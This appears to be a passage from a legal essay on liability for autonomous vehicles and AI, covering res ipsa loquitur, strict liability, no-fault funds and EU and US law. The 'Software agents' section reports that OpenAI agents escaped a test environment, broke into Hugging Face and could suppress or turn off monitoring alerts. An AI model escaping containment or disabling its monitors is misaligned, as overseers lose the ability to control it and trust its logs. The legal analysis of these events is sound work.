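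Next, the plaintiff has to name a defendant. The exclusive-control requirement is hard to apply once a car has left the factory, so Casey prefers the version in the second Restatement, under which the evidence must sufficiently rule out other people as causes. He also wants legislators to fix laws that assume a driver is human. In 2015 Google asked the federal regulator to treat its software as the driver. The regulator saw the logic but said changing the rules could take a long time, and advised Google to apply for an exemption. Michigan already treats an automated driving system as the driver under its traffic law.

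Casey then uses the Herzberg case to argue that courts should draw inferences that fit what the robot could sense. He argues that his approach would give manufacturers better incentives than strict liability, and that the same rule could cover drones, ships and delivery robots. He says it needs no major legislation, though some states would have to change their definitions of "driver".

### The California accidents

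Casey supports his argument with accident reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles. The state recorded at least 120 accidents between 2014 and September 2018, and in 86 of them the vehicle was in autonomous mode. He attributes fault to the machine in two of those 86. He says authorities resolved blame and compensation in every case, and he knows of none that went to trial.

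The sample is much less informative than it sounds. The companies wrote the reports themselves, and the rule covered any collision that damaged property, however minor. In both of Casey's examples, another driver hit the self-driving car from behind, once while it was creeping forward at a stop sign and once while it was waiting at a red light. Fault in those collisions can be decided without lidar data. The sample doesn't include the deaths of Brown and Herzberg, which happened in other states.

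These tests also had a safety driver aboard, who may have prevented the accidents that would have been hardest to judge. If the driver took over just before a crash, it could also fall among the 34 accidents outside Casey's count, even if the software had caused the problem. A safety driver is also a witness, whereas if the car is empty, the only evidence is the log and the victim's word. Casey reports that the officer in Nilsson's case took statements from both men involved, but does not mention the officer looking at any sensor data.

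Few accidents of any kind lead to a trial, so finding no trials among 86 is not surprising. At 95 percent confidence, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.4 percent. At that rate, the more than six million road accidents in the United States each year would produce over 200,000 trials. The absence of a trial also does not mean that fault was clear, because companies settle serious cases too. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports one example. Nilsson's lawsuit shows that at least one of the 86 accidents led to a dispute over fault.

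Casey acknowledges that nobody had yet formally applied res ipsa loquitur to an automated vehicle. His examples are mostly easy cases, which people resolved informally.

### The Toyota cases

The claims that Toyota cars had accelerated by themselves are a better test, because the software was in dispute and the plaintiffs could not identify the bug. Casey treats two proceedings as one, but they support him to different degrees.

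In one, a federal case in California, a Mrs. St. John said her Camry had kept accelerating while she braked. She could not identify a precise software defect, and there was no physical trace of one. Toyota argued that the only reasonable explanation was that she had pressed the wrong pedal. In 2013 the judge, without deciding whether Toyota was at fault, refused to end the case before trial because her testimony and other evidence, "much of it expert evidence", could persuade a reasonable jury.

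The other was a trial in Oklahoma, where a jury awarded the plaintiffs $3 million. Casey relies on the law professor David Vladeck, who says the jury applied res ipsa loquitur even though the plaintiffs could not isolate the cause. Toyota later settled more than 400 related cases.

Both cases suggest that a plaintiff does not have to find the faulty line of code, as do older cases, including one from 1968 in which a California appeal court applied res ipsa loquitur to an airliner's autopilot. But the plaintiff may still have to study the code. Casey does not say what the Oklahoma jury heard. If experts examined Toyota's software and told the jurors how it could fail, the verdict is an example of the expensive litigation that Abraham and Rabin fear. In the federal case, the inference depended on experts and on a driver who could testify about what her foot was doing. Neither case shows a plaintiff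 winning because the car had recorded its own mistake.

### When the manufacturer holds the records

Casey expects manufacturers to keep careful records because most of them will show that somebody else was to blame. But that motive gives a company reason to publish only the records that help it. Uber, for example, immediately released the dashcam video that misled the police chief in the Herzberg case. Herzberg's death drew a national investigation, but somebody with a broken wrist would have to get the data from the company themselves.

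A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence, though not always quickly. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family of a 19-year-old woman who died in a crash accuses Tesla of repeatedly refusing to produce records of underbody impact tests. The family asked a Florida court for sanctions that would end the case. Besides the crash log, which shows what the car did, a plaintiff may need test records like these because they may show what the manufacturer knew.

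Under res ipsa loquitur, by Baron Bramwell's reasoning in *Byrne*, a manufacturer that cannot or will not produce its log should be more likely to lose. This may be the most useful part of Casey's proposal, although it relies on the machine's record being missing. The plaintiff can still lose, as in *Coates v. Ford*, where the module had recorded nothing. Casey's steps do not include a duty to preserve logs or give them to victims, so his rule depends heavily on what the manufacturer chooses to keep.

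### Software agents

Casey says his approach would work for all kinds of robots, which he defines broadly enough to include software. A recent dispute over AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, suggests that his approach would be harder to use with such programs.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16 California sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's Office says the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging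 Face hack*, 2026).

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. California did not plead negligence or product liability, so its case will not test whether a court can infer negligence from an agent's behavior. Its choice does not show that ordinary tort claims are unavailable. Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and its ten counts include two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

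If Hugging Face sued for negligence and relied on res ipsa loquitur, it could easily show that OpenAI had control, since the agents were running in OpenAI's own test. It would have more difficulty showing that agents do not ordinarily escape unless somebody is careless. People know from experience that barrels stay in warehouses and that careful drivers do not hit parked cars, but nobody has comparable experience with agents. In *Escola* an engineer's testimony filled a similar gap, but it is hard to see who could give such testimony about the containment of an AI agent. These agents got into Hugging Face partly through a previously unknown vulnerability, which a careful company might also have missed.

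California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. A large number of incidents could mean that escapes happen even when a company takes reasonable care, which would undermine the inference of negligence from an escape. It could also mean that OpenAI knew about the danger and kept going, which would be direct evidence of negligence and make the inference unnecessary.

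The difference between the two numbers also shows how much depends on access to the company's records. California could serve an investigative subpoena on OpenAI before suing, as its Attorney General's Office did in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), but a private victim normally has to sue first. Even the company's records may be incomplete, because OpenAI has found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A car's sensors record a crash whether or not the driving software made a mistake, but an agent that can disable its monitor may leave no reliable log of what it did.

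## The case for making makers pay regardless of fault

Some scholars would make the manufacturer pay for an accident that nobody can explain, regardless of fault, because its machine caused the harm. Others would extend this rule to every accident involving a highly automated machine. Some of this work came before Abbott's and Casey's, and Casey wrote partly to answer it.

### Accidents nobody can explain

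Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, accepts that existing law can handle most driverless accidents. Discussing Toyota, which had received more than 60,000 complaints of sudden acceleration, he argues, as Casey later did, that when a failure is common and follows a pattern, a court can reasonably infer a defect even if engineers cannot find it.

Vladeck imagines a one-time accident, with no pattern to help explain it. A Mrs. Arnold darts in front of a driverless car. Its designers programmed it to avoid hitting people if at all possible, and they knew it could hit a brick wall without unreasonable risk to its passengers, so it should brake and steer into the wall. Instead it brakes gently and hits her, and nobody can trace the mistake to a defect.

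He expects her to have great difficulty recovering anything. The car's mechanical parts worked, so he rules out a manufacturing defect. To prove a design defect, she would need experts to show that a safer design was worth its cost, and jurors might find the car's choice sensible because it spared the passengers. The car's log would show how gently it braked, but not that a careful manufacturer would have prevented the accident. Her lawyer could reply that a car that doesn't follow its programming has departed from its intended design, which is a manufacturing defect. Vladeck concedes that there may turn out to be no truly inexplicable accidents.

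He wants courts to impose strict liability for any that do occur. He argues that the victim should not bear the loss, that the companies can spread it through their prices, and that the money is better spent on victims than on lawyers and experts. He also thinks a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an uncertain search for fault. Courts impose strict liability for blasting because it is unusually dangerous, but he does not make that argument about driverless cars, which he expects to be much safer than the cars they replace.

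The car's sensors, computer and code may come from different companies, and it may be unclear whose part failed. Vladeck would make all these companies jointly liable, adapting the "common enterprise" liability that courts apply to groups of related companies. Otherwise the car's manufacturer would probably pay alone, since it could not recover from a supplier without evidence that the supplier's part was defective. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin consider joint liability unnecessary because manufacturers can estimate these risks in advance and decide in their supply contracts who will pay.

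### A fund instead of lawsuits

Abraham and Rabin published their proposal in 2019, after Abbott's article and before Casey's. It goes much further than Vladeck's because it also covers accidents with obvious causes. They would keep ordinary tort law until a quarter of the vehicles registered in the United States can drive themselves without relying on a person to take over (levels 4 and 5). Congress would then replace most injury lawsuits over these vehicles with a fund that manufacturers pay for. They call this "Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility" and say the 25 percent figure is a placeholder.

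The fund would pay for bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of such a vehicle, whether the victim was a passenger, a pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist. Nobody would have to prove a defect or a careless act. Victims would receive:

- their medical expenses, apart from small copayments;
- up to $1 million in lost wages;
- up to $500,000 for the pain and suffering of specified permanent or long-term injuries.

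The heirs of someone who died would receive up to $1 million. Manufacturers would at first contribute according to their market share and then, once there was enough data, each would pay according to how often and how badly its vehicles hurt people.

In return, victims would give up the right to sue over defects, even an ordinary brake failure. They could still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct where state law allows it, and could sue outsiders such as a hacker or a vandal who drops something from an overpass. The fund would not pay for property damage or for injuries caused by an owner's negligence, such as failing to install a software update. It also would not pay a cyclist who rides into the back of a car that is stopping properly, because the car's operation did not cause that injury.

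Oscar Nilsson, the motorcyclist in San Francisco, would have had a much simpler claim. He would not have had to show that the Cruise car drove badly, and his own carelessness would have mattered only if he was so responsible for the collision that it hardly arose from the car's operation. Abraham and Rabin expect few disputes over that exclusion.

Like Casey, they reject judging a machine's safety by comparing it with human drivers. They point out that a chainsaw's guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one without a guard.

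How much money the fund would save is less clear. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1986 RAND study in which injured people received only 52 percent of the money spent on car accident cases. But they cite a 1991 RAND estimate that a no-fault system would reduce transaction costs only from 33 percent to 26 percent. Both studies concern human drivers. The saving could be larger if lawsuits over driving software prove as expensive as Abraham and Rabin fear.

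Gifford also expects autonomous vehicles to end up under something like workers' compensation, with limited payments and no need to prove fault. He bases this on how the law responded to earlier technologies. In his account, the liability rule depends on how often and how severely a technology injures people, how hard claims are to prove, and how useful the technology is.

### The activity-level argument

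Another argument for strict liability is economic, and would hold even if fault were easy to prove. In *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Wagner traces it to a 1980 paper by Steven Shavell. Negligence and strict liability both give people a reason to take due care, but only strict liability also affects how much of the activity they do.

Suppose a robotaxi trip is worth $3 more to a passenger than it costs to run, but causes $5 of expected harm to other people even though the company takes due care. Under negligence, the company does not pay for that harm, so the trip goes ahead and society loses $2. Under strict liability, the fare has to cover the $5, so the passenger does not take the trip.

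But she may take a human-driven car instead of staying at home. Suppose that trip is also worth $3 to her but causes $8 of expected harm, again despite due care. If the human driver is liable only for negligence, she takes the trip and society loses $5.

| Rule for the robotaxi | Rule for the human driver | What the passenger does | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Negligence | Takes either one | $2 or $5 |
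| Strict liability | Negligence | Takes the human-driven car | $5 |
| Negligence | Strict liability | Takes the robotaxi | $2 |
| Strict liability | Strict liability | Stays at home | $0 |

The example supports Abbott's complaint about unequal treatment, since strict liability for the machine alone can do worse than negligence for both. It gives less support to his remedy, negligence for both, because that rule gives the passenger no reason to choose the safer car, whereas strict liability for both does. If each trip were worth $6 to her, she would take the robotaxi under strict liability for both, and society would gain $1. Under negligence for both, she might take the human-driven car, and society would then lose $2.

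Making every human driver strictly liable would be a major change, however, and Abraham and Rabin do not propose it. While ordinary cars remained on the road, their fund would make the price of an automated car include the cost of injuries that careful human drivers do not have to pay for. They suggest that if the fund covered people in ordinary cars, buyers of automated cars could get a tax credit for part of the cost of compensating those people. That would reduce the imbalance without changing the rule for human drivers.

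Shavell later came to doubt ordinary strict liability for autonomous vehicles. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), he concludes that once most vehicles drive themselves, strict manufacturer liability would tend to leave accident risks the same as they would be with no liability.

When two driverless cars crash, making each manufacturer pay for the harm to the other car's occupants gives neither side a reason to spend more on preventing the crash than it would with no liability. Suppose each car's occupants suffer $100,000 of harm. With no liability, each side bears its own $100,000. If each manufacturer has to pay, each side pays out $100,000 and gets $100,000 back for its own injuries, so it is still $100,000 worse off.

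Shavell proposes a form of strict liability in which the damages go to the state. Each side would bear its own $100,000 loss and pay the state another $100,000, so it would face the full cost of the crash. But victims would have to rely on their own insurance, and Vladeck wants strict liability mainly to compensate victims. Abraham and Rabin's fund would compensate them, but each manufacturer would cover only the occupants of its own car, so it would still face only half the cost of a crash like this one. The problem does not arise in the same way when a car hits a pedestrian, because no manufacturer pays on the pedestrian's behalf for harm to the car.

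### Paying for other people's mistakes

Casey mainly objects that strict liability would make careful manufacturers pay for accidents that other people caused. In nearly all of the California accidents he counted, the self-driving car was not at fault. He also cites estimates that human error causes as many as 94 percent of road accidents and manufacturers' errors less than 3 percent. Those estimates describe roads full of human drivers, though, so they are a poor guide to what will cause accidents once most cars drive themselves. He adds that when cars were new, lawyers similarly argued that people who drove "devil wagons" should be as strictly liable as people who kept vicious dogs.

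The manufacturer could pay the victim and then recover the money from whoever was careless. Epstein (2020), in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, would give every autonomous vehicle an identifier that names one party with enough money to pay for the losses the vehicle causes. That party could seek contribution from other vehicles, the highway's operator or companies further up the supply chain. The victim would deal with one defendant instead of working out who was to blame.

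Epstein also ties liability to the rules of the road. His rule disregards how much care anybody took, but a robotaxi hit by another car while waiting properly at a red light would not have broken any traffic rule. Epstein's rule would also impose liability for Abbott's car that runs a red light, so he and Abbott are closer on ordinary traffic accidents than the labels "negligence" and "strict liability" suggest.

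A manufacturer that pays a victim will not always be able to recover the money from a careless driver. About 13 percent of American drivers had no liability insurance in 2015, and many of them could not repay a large award. The manufacturer would have to absorb those losses, which would otherwise fall on the victim, but it can spread them over everyone who buys its cars.

Abraham and Rabin have a weaker answer to Casey, because they would prefer to stop people in automated cars from suing negligent human drivers. Manufacturers would then pay, through the fund, for some crashes that drunk drivers caused. Abraham and Rabin think this would encourage manufacturers to build cars better at avoiding drunk drivers. They find it harder to justify paying the drunk driver's own medical bills, and suggest excluding people whose extreme negligence caused a crash in which the automated car played almost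 no part.

Casey also thinks these scholars exaggerate the burden of litigation. He expects passengers to rely on the fleet's insurance, as Uber and Lyft passengers already can, with up to $1 million of coverage during a trip. He admits in a footnote, however, that some victims will be third parties. Nilsson and Elaine Herzberg were both third parties, and neither had passenger insurance from a ride-hailing company.

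### Fairness to the victim

Suppose a robotaxi mounts the sidewalk and breaks a pedestrian's leg, and a thorough investigation finds that nobody was careless. Under negligence the pedestrian pays for the broken leg while the company keeps the fares. Vladeck considers this unfair because the pedestrian did nothing wrong and the people who benefit from the technology can share the cost. (Mrs. Arnold, who ran into the road, is not a very good example of a blameless victim.)

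Many philosophers of tort law would ask why the company should owe the money. They see tort law as corrective justice, which requires a person who wrongs someone to repair that wrong. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, describes how a machine that keeps learning may do harm that nobody can trace to a wrongful act by its designer, manufacturer or user. The victim then bears the loss, but it is hard to say who wronged them. If the only reason to make the manufacturer pay is that it can spread the loss, a public fund or compulsory insurance could do the same.

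The fairness argument also applies to injuries caused by people. A pedestrian hit by a careful human driver also gets nothing under negligence, and did no more to deserve the injury than a robotaxi's victim. Anyone who would compensate only the robotaxi's victim has to explain why the two should be treated differently. A manufacturer can spread the loss more easily than a single driver can, but most drivers have insurance, which also spreads it.

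Abbott replies that most people would rather avoid an injury than be compensated for it more easily. If strict liability delays machines that are much safer than people, it will help some victims but leave others with injuries the machines would have prevented. This argument works only if strict liability does delay the machines, and Abbott's fatality arithmetic does not show by how much. Abraham and Rabin, who also offer no measurement, expect the effect to be minimal because the technology promises large profits and contributions to a fund would be steadier than the cost of lawsuits.

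### Harms too large to pay for

The law professor Gabriel Weil extends the case for strict liability to advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Unlike Vladeck, he bases his case on danger, arguing that courts should treat training and deploying some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting. If they did, Hugging Face would not have to show in a suit over the July 2026 break-in that AI agents escape only when somebody has been careless.

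Ordinary damages cannot fully deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than it and its insurers could pay. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal such a risk. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of harm, and the way it failed had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe instead. The expected cost of that catastrophe was $100 million, so the court would add that amount to the award. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require either.

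The difficulty is estimating the 1 in 10,000 chance. If the real chance was 1 in 1,000, the extra award should be $1 billion, and if it was 1 in 100,000, it should be $10 million. A jury would have to choose between these figures based on testimony from experts whose estimates may differ by even more. But leaving the risk out treats it as zero, which is probably a worse guess.

### Where the law stands

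Under the European Union's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, victims do not have to prove negligence, but they do have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The law applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

The directive makes both easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. The duty to disclose fills a gap in Casey's proposal, and the presumption about malfunctions resembles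 his inference of fault. The pedestrian with the broken leg might well benefit from that presumption, but somebody hurt by a car that was as safe as people are entitled to expect would still get nothing.

The European Commission proposed a fault-based AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people suing for negligence by letting courts presume, in some cases, that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. Without it, such claims still depend on each country's own law.

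Most tort law in the United States is state law. Casey reports that Michigan's law on automated vehicles makes manufacturers assume liability and insure their fleets for accidents in which the driverless system is at fault, so the law is fault-based. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product-liability claim against AI developers. The bill would apply a reasonable-care test to design and warnings, but strict liability to a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

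The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes further. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. As described, this liability is strict, because it would apply however careful the developer had been. The draft has one Republican backer and is not law.
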